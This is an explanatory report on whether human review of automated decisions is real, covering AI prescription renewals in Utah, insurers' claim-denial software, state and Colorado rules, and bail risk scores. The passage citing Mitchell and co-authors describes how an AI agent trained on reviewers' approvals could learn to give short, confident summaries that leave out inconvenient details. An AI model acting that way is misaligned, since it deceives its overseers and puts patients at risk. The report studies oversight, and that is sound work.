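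Utah's waiver is some evidence against the idea that laws requiring human review fall because the organisations they cover are losing business. Utah said it wanted to improve access to care, and its memo cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. But a waiver also gives one company an advantage over its rivals, which gives them a reason to ask for their own. If enough of them get one, the requirement could remain law while covering fewer and fewer patients.

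Renewals were an obvious place to start. They make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to TechBuzz News (2026), and many follow a standard set of questions. Doctors often see them as a chore, so they may resist losing renewals less than losing diagnoses. Patients can also take a renewal elsewhere without leaving their doctor. They can compare a $4 fee with the cost and delay of an appointment, whereas patients with insurance don't see most hospital prices.

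The fee makes little sense if a doctor checks every case. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes per check, so each check costs $5. In phase one, the check alone costs more than the patient pays. In phase three, if the AI still refers 28 requests in 100 and doctors sample 10% of the rest, they will check about 35, at an average cost of about $1.76 per request. Cutting referrals from 28 to 10 would reduce that average to 95 cents.

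Doctronic therefore has a financial reason, as well as a medical one, to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office has said it is in no rush for that.

Fear of lawsuits could lead a company to keep a doctor it didn't legally need, but it would have much less reason to do so if it could avoid paying for its mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap.

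### The missed sign that treatment should change

Suppose a man takes metformin, a common diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, and his kidneys are slowly failing. He feels well and collects his pills on time. A blood test would show that he needs a lower dose or a different drug, but the pharmacy database contains only what he was prescribed and when he collected it. The chatbot can ask whether he is up to date with his tests, but he may wrongly think he is.

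If the AI renews the prescription, a reviewing doctor may well agree, because the doctor judges the case from the information the AI gathered. The renewal then counts as a success in the agreement rate. If the man falls ill a year later, perhaps nobody will connect his illness with the renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged much of this problem in a memo. It conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It argued that the drug list reduces the danger by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, and in the same memo the office cited a kidney test as an example of information relevant to that drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment, but patients could decline both.

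The best defence of the AI is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. The AI may ask patients whose renewals were handled this way more questions than anyone did before. Other patients might have run out of pills while waiting for an appointment, and doctors' records wouldn't show any resulting harm as a bad decision.

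The referrals also skew which mistakes the company sees. If the AI is too cautious, a doctor sees the case and can point out the mistake, but if it is too lenient in phase three, there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor will look. A company that adjusts its AI based on the mistakes it sees will therefore tend to make the AI more lenient. Car lenders have the opposite problem, since the mistakes they don't see are their bad refusals.

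Waiting for serious harm would be a slow way to find out whether AI renewals are less safe than ordinary ones. If 5 patients in 1,000 suffered serious harm each year under ordinary renewals and 6 under the AI, a trial would need about 86,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the first two phases in Utah cover 1,250 patients in total.

Utah could learn much sooner by inviting a random sample of patients for blood tests and a full appointment shortly after the AI renewed their prescriptions, and counting how often the doctor changed the treatment. It could do the same for patients with ordinary renewals. If doctors changed the treatment of 15% of the AI's patients and 10% of the others, a study with about 700 people in each group would have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

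## Health insurance claims: review that lasts seconds

Doctronic earns its fee when its AI approves a renewal, whereas an American health insurer saves money when its software refuses a claim. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each such refusal.

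### Where a doctor or nurse comes in

A claim reaches the insurer as a set of codes for the patient's diagnosis and treatment. Software checks that the patient is covered, the codes are valid and the price matches the contract, and it pays most claims without anyone looking at them. For some expensive care, the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay, which is called prior authorisation. During a long stay in a nursing home, it may decide every few days whether to keep paying.

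If the insurer doubts that the care is medically necessary, a nurse usually compares the patient's records with written guidelines. The nurse can approve the claim, but normally sends a proposed refusal to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff. A patient who disagrees can appeal to a different doctor at the insurer, and then usually to an outside reviewer.

Of all the decisions in medicine, reviewing insurance claims looks most like lending. An insurer makes millions of similar decisions, each with a price, and sees the saving from a refusal at once. But a lender loses its own money on a bad loan, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money. The patient pays the bill or goes without care, and any resulting illness may appear years later, when another company insures them.

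Competition can make this worse. Healthy people choosing a plan can compare premiums and dental benefits, but they can't easily see how the insurer treats someone recovering from a stroke. An insurer that refuses more care can therefore offer lower premiums or better dental benefits and gain customers. Those who later fall ill may find it hard to leave. Employers choose the insurer for most working people. Older people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, can return to the traditional programme, but in most states insurers can then refuse to sell them a policy for the costs it doesn't cover.

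Lawsuits do little to correct this imbalance. Under the federal law that governs most employer plans, a patient who sues and wins generally gets the denied benefit and perhaps legal fees, but no damages for getting sicker in the meantime.

### Cigna's PxDx system

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. It is much simpler than current AI. If a test doesn't match an accepted diagnosis, the software marks the claim for refusal. According to former employees, the company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

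Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work, or under three weeks for one full-time doctor. If they had spent five minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed more than 70 full-time doctors for those two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had handled.

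Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop anyone from getting care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, didn't accept that the system was created to speed up payment, because the company had been paying these claims before the system existed.

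In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without any review, so for that test the software had no careful doctor to replace. Cigna's staff calculated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay for the test than to refuse it that way. PxDx made refusal profitable by removing almost all of the review, though a doctor still signed each refusal because the law required it.

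Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, Cigna would keep about 95% of the savings.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the few who appealed. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

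Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, said his team had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed across the industry. The method seems to have spread more by imitation than by competitive displacement, at least partly because people took it with them when they changed employers. There is no public evidence that insurers without it were losing customers.

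Some Cigna executives had wondered whether such quick refusals were legal, but the company's lawyers approved them. Maryland's insurance regulator later said that a doctor who was rubber-stamping the software's output would have trouble complying with the state's law. The Hospitalist reported that patients in California had sued Cigna, alleging that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review the state requires. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

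### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The software in the case against UnitedHealth is nH Predict, which the company's subsidiary naviHealth built. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, nH Predict compares them with a database of about six million patients and estimates how many days of care they will need.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023. They allege that the company let nH Predict override doctors' judgement and knew that about 90% of the refusals patients challenged were later reversed. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, describes these allegations in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial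 Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* and adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said that the software is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's.

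Separately from the lawsuit, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents in which managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. Potter says that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If managers enforced the target, even a reviewer with time to read the whole file could not safely act on it, so it wouldn't matter much that a person formally made each decision.

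No court has found that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. A federal judge dismissed some of their claims in 2025 but let them argue that the company broke its contracts. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over a broad set of documents about its use of AI. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

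### What rare appeals hide

The plaintiffs' 90% describes only the refusals that patients appealed, which is about two in every thousand if only 0.2% of patients appealed. Many news stories have nonetheless called it nH Predict's "error rate". Even if every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one right, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong.

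Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage as a whole, but still too rare to narrow down the error rate much. In 2023 its insurers made nearly 50 million prior-authorisation decisions and refused 3.2 million requests, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about 307,000 refusals, or 10% of the total, were reversed. On the same assumption as before, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 10% to 98%.

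Insurers have the same selective labels problem as lenders. Lenders want to solve it because some of the people they refuse would have been profitable. But an insurer learns of a wrong refusal only if the patient complains, and then it has to pay, so it has little reason to look for others.

An outside reviewer can check a random sample of refusals instead of waiting for appeals. The US health department's inspector general did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its doctors checked 250 prior-authorisation refusals that large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and concluded that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

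So the 80% success rate on appeal is a poor guide to refusals in general, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often send in documents that the first reviewer never had. Even at a 13% error rate, though, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 400,000 requests in 2023. The inspector general also looked at refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and traced many of the wrong ones to human mistakes, such as overlooking a document, rather than to software.

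### Why more time may not be enough

Nobody can review a medical file carefully in 1.2 seconds. A regulator might require longer reviews, but people who check a machine's work all day tend to stop looking closely even when nobody is rushing them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces plans, explanations and requests for permission faster than a person can check them. Most requests are harmless, so the person gets used to approving them. People also tend to accept a suggestion that they see before forming their own view. They get less practice at the task themselves, as doctors may with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

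The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approvals as if each one meant it did well, the agent will learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer approves. In insurance, that might be a short, confident summary that omits an inconvenient detail from the patient's notes. The paper presents this as a risk, not a measured effect, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers' own accounts of their work.

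Wrong advice can mislead other clinicians as well as radiologists, even when they have the whole case in front of them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing trouble, including chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a good AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 11 points when the advice came from models the researchers had built to be biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

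Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did little to help them spot bad advice, and their accuracy still fell by about 9 points. The clinicians were judging online cases with no patient at risk, but they also had no quota to meet. An insurance doctor has less reason than they did to question the AI's advice.

Mitchell and her co-authors disagree with people who expect reviewers to adapt to AI agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that authorising an agent's action is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Reviewers seem especially unlikely to adapt in insurance, because people learn to distrust a tool by seeing it fail. If 95% of patients don't appeal, a medical director rarely finds out which refusals were mistakes.

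### Laws that require a real reviewer

California responded with SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025. It allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Software can help, but it can't base its conclusion solely on data about other patients. Other states have since passed their own versions.

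| Law | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2025) | A qualified professional decides after considering the patient's own records | How much time or attention counts as considering them |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | Software can't make a refusal, even in part, and officials may inspect its use | Whether marking a claim for refusal already makes part of the decision |
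| Nebraska LB 77 (2026) | AI can't be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds | Whether a doctor's quick agreement counts as a second basis |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2026) | A medical director reviews each refusal personally, using independent judgement | How an official would check that the judgement was independent |

PxDx, as former employees described it, would break most of these rules. It probably broke some older ones too, yet Cigna used it for more than a decade. The newer laws state more clearly what a reviewer must do, but they don't much help officials find out whether reviewers did it. They also don't apply to many patients' plans. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage plans and employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so state insurance laws generally can't control either, and SB 1120 would not have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California.

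Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to judge each patient individually and to have a suitable health professional review refusals on medical grounds. But Medicare is also bringing AI-assisted refusals into its traditional programme, which used to require very little prior authorisation (fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, according to Potter).

In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's rules.

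Medicare pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that the person who oversees a machine should not benefit from approving its output. In WISeR, the clinician works for a company that earns more when a refusal stands. Traditional Medicare doesn't need to take customers from anyone, so competition can't explain the pilot, which copied a private practice to save public money.

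### Colorado and the score on the screen

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that instead put the burden of proof on the organisation. The rules implement a state law that applies if a machine's output "materially influences" a decision about jobs, loans, housing, health care or insurance, among other things.

Rule 6.2 makes it harder for an organisation to escape the rules by saying that the machine gave a score but a person decided. If the machine ranks, scores, classifies or recommends, and someone at the organisation reviews the result before or while deciding, the state presumes that the result influenced the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the rules in which a manager interviews every job candidate, reads their work and also looks at an AI score. Even then, the state starts by presuming that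 the score mattered.

The manager could probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. Under the rules, such evidence can show that the decider analysed substantial information other than the score, with enough time, expertise and authority to do so, and also that the organisation made a decision that went against the machine. A manager who simply hired the top name on the AI's list could not rebut the presumption.

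The wording changed during drafting. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would have applied the presumption only if the decision matched the machine's output. The same draft listed questions for judging whether an output was too minor to count, including whether the decider "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT [automated decision-making technology] output." PxDx's output would clearly have counted under that question.

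California's new privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, create nearly the opposite incentive. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules don't apply if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. So a company can avoid them by naming a human reviewer, as long as nobody checks closely what that reviewer does.

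Business groups think Colorado has gone too far. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to fit the wording of the law. The objection has some force, because a reviewer can see a score without it changing the decision. But only the organisation can know how its reviewers work, and without a presumption it would have little reason to keep records.

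The presumption determines only whether the law applies, so an organisation that can't rebut it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The organisation must then tell people about the machine's role in an adverse decision and offer them a human review, in which AI may not assist. An insurer might find this cheaper than having someone read every file properly. If as few people request the review as Cigna expected to appeal, 95% of refusals will never get that review.

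Enforcement is also uncertain. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. As with SB 1120, federal law may keep the rules from applying to many health plans.

### Telling a review from a signature

Colorado asks for the right kind of evidence, but an organisation can manufacture some of it. To show disagreement with its software, a company can have reviewers occasionally overrule the software on claims worth $50. A low rate of disagreement could mean either that the reviewers have stopped thinking or that the software is usually right.

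Mitchell and her co-authors suggest monitoring how long reviews take and whether reviewers slow down for harder cases. These checks can expose fake reviews, but passing them doesn't prove that a review was real. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the files, but doctors could average five minutes by leaving files open while they did something else. Cigna's monthly scorecards already held much of the data a regulator would have needed for these checks, though Cigna used them to track its doctors' output.

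The most convincing test of human review is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. An insurer, or a regulator working with it, could add 50 clearly wrong refusals to a medical director's ordinary workload. If the doctor stopped 45 of them, the doctor's true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 79% and 96%. A doctor who signs refusals in batches would stop none. The doctors mustn't be able to recognise the planted cases, and the insurer must cancel any that get through. None of the state laws in the table requires such a test, and neither do Colorado's rules as Staney describes them.

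A regulator could also repeat the inspector general's exercise every year. If it sent 400 randomly chosen refusals from each large insurer to outside doctors, it could estimate each insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points. At an assumed $300 per case, this would cost $120,000 per insurer, about a twentieth of what Cigna expected to save each year on one nerve test. The results wouldn't show whether a human had actually reviewed the refusals, since good software with a nominal reviewer might pass. But if the regulator fined insurers for the errors it found, they would have a financial reason to employ doctors who catch mistakes.

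## Courts and private arbitration: bail judges and AI arbitrators

Nobody can check a judge's decision to jail a defendant before trial the way an outside doctor can check whether an insurer should have paid a refused claim, because nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released. Courts also have no competitors that could take their cases. Private arbitration is a useful comparison because the two sides of a dispute choose and pay for the arbitrator.

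### What a bail judge has to predict

Soon after the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, refuse release, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go home. In most states, the judge is supposed to base the decision on whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime, not on whether the defendant is guilty.

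Many courts give the judge a risk score that predicts the same things. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, uses the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime on scales from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A formula that can vary by place turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

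### An algorithm for New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. It estimates that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In the New York data behind these figures, "crime" means a missed court date, because state law told judges to consider only that risk, as the more detailed working paper explains (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). Kleinberg and colleagues also found that violent crime would fall, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

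The data cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and faced a bail decision. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained the algorithm on some of the cases and tested it on others. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and combined a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. An ordinary regression also beat the judges, though by less, so a fairly simple equation could outperform bail judges as well as car underwriters.

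Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% missed a court date, which suggests that the judges did not have reliable information that these defendants were safer than the algorithm predicted.

The harder problem was that nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty.

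Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The court can test whether an algorithm would have chosen the strict judge's ten extra detentions better by starting with the 90 people the lenient judge released and removing the ten with the highest predicted risk. Because the court knows how all 90 behaved, it can count the missed court dates among the remaining 80 and compare them with those among the strict judge's 80, without guessing how anyone would have behaved.

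The stricter judges in New York jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group did, and crime was 18.7% lower. If they had used predicted risk to choose which extra defendants to jail, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing 13 points more.

The headline figures required a stronger assumption because they involve releasing people judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released, much as lenders do in reject inference. If judges jailed people for good reasons that don't appear in the records, the headline figures are too high. The researchers still found gains under fairly extreme assumptions about these hidden reasons.

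They also found evidence that judges don't gain much by seeing the defendant. They trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts, and it did better than the judges themselves. Whatever else influenced the real judges, perhaps a defendant's clothes or manner, seems to have made their predictions worse on average.

In a later, more cautious analysis of New York judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't support a claim that nearly every judge predicts risk badly.

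Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use the algorithm as an aid and didn't propose letting it decide. Any gain from such an aid depends on what judges do with its advice.

### What judges do with the scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider risk scores. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and drifted back towards their old habits over the following years. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose somewhat. The law did not come close to producing the gains later projected in the New York simulation.

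One explanation is that judges overrule the score in the wrong cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often reject it. A judge might reject it because they prefer to release more people, which isn't a prediction error, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the cases of more lenient judges, who had received similar defendants more or less by chance.

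At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about the same experience and politics as their colleagues, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

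A lender with results like these could keep the best tenth of its underwriters and automate the work of the rest. A court can't ordinarily dismiss a judge for predicting badly, but it could show weaker judges how their overrides turned out.

### A trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial, which is rare in bail research. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise, and in randomly selected cases they first saw the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases and found that seeing the PSA did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

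Random assignment removes some of the guesswork about people who were given bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the PSA, judges release 700 people who then stay out of trouble, and with it they release 720. Since the groups were formed by chance, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judges with the PSA must therefore have imposed needless bail on about 20 fewer people, though nobody can say which ones. In the real trial, there was no clear difference between the groups.

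The judges did follow the PSA a little more often when they could see it:

| Outcome of the case | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, with hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

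The trial never let the PSA decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for how it would have done. Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed. Whether the judges were the better choice depended on how much a needless bail order mattered compared with the harm bail was meant to prevent. If the aim was to prevent violent crime, the judges were better even when a needless order counted only about a third as much as a release that ended in violence. If the aim was to prevent missed court dates, they were better only when a needless order counted at least about 1.6 times as much as a missed date. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any weighting.

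Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the studies in which algorithms beat judges may come from the PSA's threshold for recommending cash bail. In the cases where judges didn't see it, the PSA recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judges imposed it 25.2% of the time. Only about 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent crime. When such crimes are that rare, a rule that sets bail more often will usually make more mistakes, even if it ranks defendants by risk well. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies avoided this problem by comparing people and algorithms at equal release rates. Dane County could adjust its formula to recommend bail less often, and the PSA might then look better.

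But the line can't fully explain why the advice didn't help. Judges who thought the PSA too harsh could treat it as a ranking and set their own threshold, and they still made no fewer mistakes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, decide the same cases, and its decisions too were harsher and less accurate than the judges'. This is weak evidence about current AI, because today's models are far stronger and Llama 3 was given only the dozen facts that go into the PSA. A bail judge can also read the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. *Triage Score* (2026), which evaluates the PSA with data from a related trial, uses a language model to include those accounts in its analysis.

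### Why the judges are still there

Competition would not have removed judges even if all the evidence had been against them, because defendants can't take their cases to another court. This means r in the model is about zero.

A county can save more money by improving a judge's decisions than by removing the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of jailing someone at around $30,000 a year and the average stay in New York City at about two months, or about $5,000 per detention. If a courtroom costs $600 an hour to run and a bail hearing takes six minutes, automating the hearing would save $60, while avoiding one unnecessary detention would save more than 80 times as much. A county can pursue the larger saving by giving the judge a risk score, without a fight over who decides.

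The law also assigns the decision to a judge. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring anyone they arrest on suspicion of a crime promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. American federal law gives the bail decision to a "judicial officer". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, but not treat it as the deciding factor. Human review is therefore mandatory in these decisions, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that it often makes the outcome worse.

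The law protects the judge's role more firmly when the state wants to hold someone than when it wants to let them go. In the full set of New York arrests that Kleinberg and colleagues started from, nearly one in five ended with the police issuing a ticket to appear in court and sending the person home, without a bail hearing. Kentucky has gone further and let court staff release some people accused of minor offences on the basis of a risk score, without waiting for a judge. So software could take over many of the easy releases with little legal change, while judges kept the cases in which someone might go to jail. (Breast screening in Copenhagen divides the work in a similar way, with most attention going to the scans that look risky.)

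Another obstacle is disagreement about what a good decision is. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges were trying to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, withstand public scrutiny and impose the mildest conditions that would work. They cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsher conditions that eased the tensions between these goals. Even with a more accurate score, they would still have to decide which goal should give way.

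Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge wouldn't necessarily sentence better, since a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody records. They chose to study bail because its legal purpose is narrow. Evidence from bail therefore does little to show whether machines should take over the rest of a criminal judge's work.

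Judges also have a personal reason to want the score, though not to be replaced by it. They may face public anger if someone they release commits a murder, but they will probably never find out if they jail a harmless person. Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Albright explains this by saying that judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. A score that looks authoritative can serve this purpose even if it is no more accurate than the judge.

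### Do people care who decides?

Courts may keep human judges for the sake of legitimacy, even when the evidence favours software. Legitimacy also has practical value, since people obey the law partly because they think it is fair.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this on 1,710 Americans. Each read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a light sentence for manslaughter. Some read that a person had made the decision and others that an algorithm had, but both were described as highly competent. The stories also varied in whether the man had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision.

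On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure about 0.47 points less fair than the person's. The gap was somewhat larger for a sentencing decision that could add ten years to a prison term than for a dispute over a $2,500 camera refund, but the difference could have been chance.

A second experiment used only the bail story, and its 5,086 participants rated the human judge 0.58 points higher than the algorithm. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.30. Both helped the algorithm about as much as the human judge, even though the algorithm's hearing consisted of John talking to a computer that transcribed what he said. An algorithm with a hearing and reasoning people could follow therefore scored about the same as a human judge with neither.

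A court could use this to make automation acceptable. Many bail hearings are short and judges don't always explain their decisions, whereas software could run an hour-long hearing and provide its reasoning at little extra cost. But the comparison favors the software, because a human judge who also gave a hearing and clear reasons would still have been about 0.6 points ahead.

Participants seemed to prefer a human judge mostly because they expected better decisions. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Another 12% came from beliefs about whether the judge understood John's point of view, and only 2% from beliefs about whether John felt able to speak. These estimates rest on strong assumptions about how the beliefs affect each other. If they are roughly right, about half of the public's resistance could fade as people saw machines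 get decisions right. In bail, though, selective labels make it hard to show that machines do.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two more experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions closed completely, even if the person gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer could make people accept a badly flawed algorithm.

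So legitimacy matters separately from accuracy, but it is a stronger reason to keep a judge in the courtroom than to give that judge time to think. Nominal review would satisfy most of the participants at a fraction of the cost. The exception was Black liberals, for whom a human reviewer closed only part of the gap. That matters for bail because nearly half of the defendants in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data were African American.

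All these participants read about a stranger and had nothing at stake, so the experiments can't show whether a real defendant would be less likely to return to court after a machine set the bail. They may be a better guide to how voters would react, since voters also mostly read about other people's cases. Defendants can't take their cases to another court system, so voters are the people most able to punish a court system for how it decides.

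### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. They usually agree to this in advance, in a contract clause. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, is binding.

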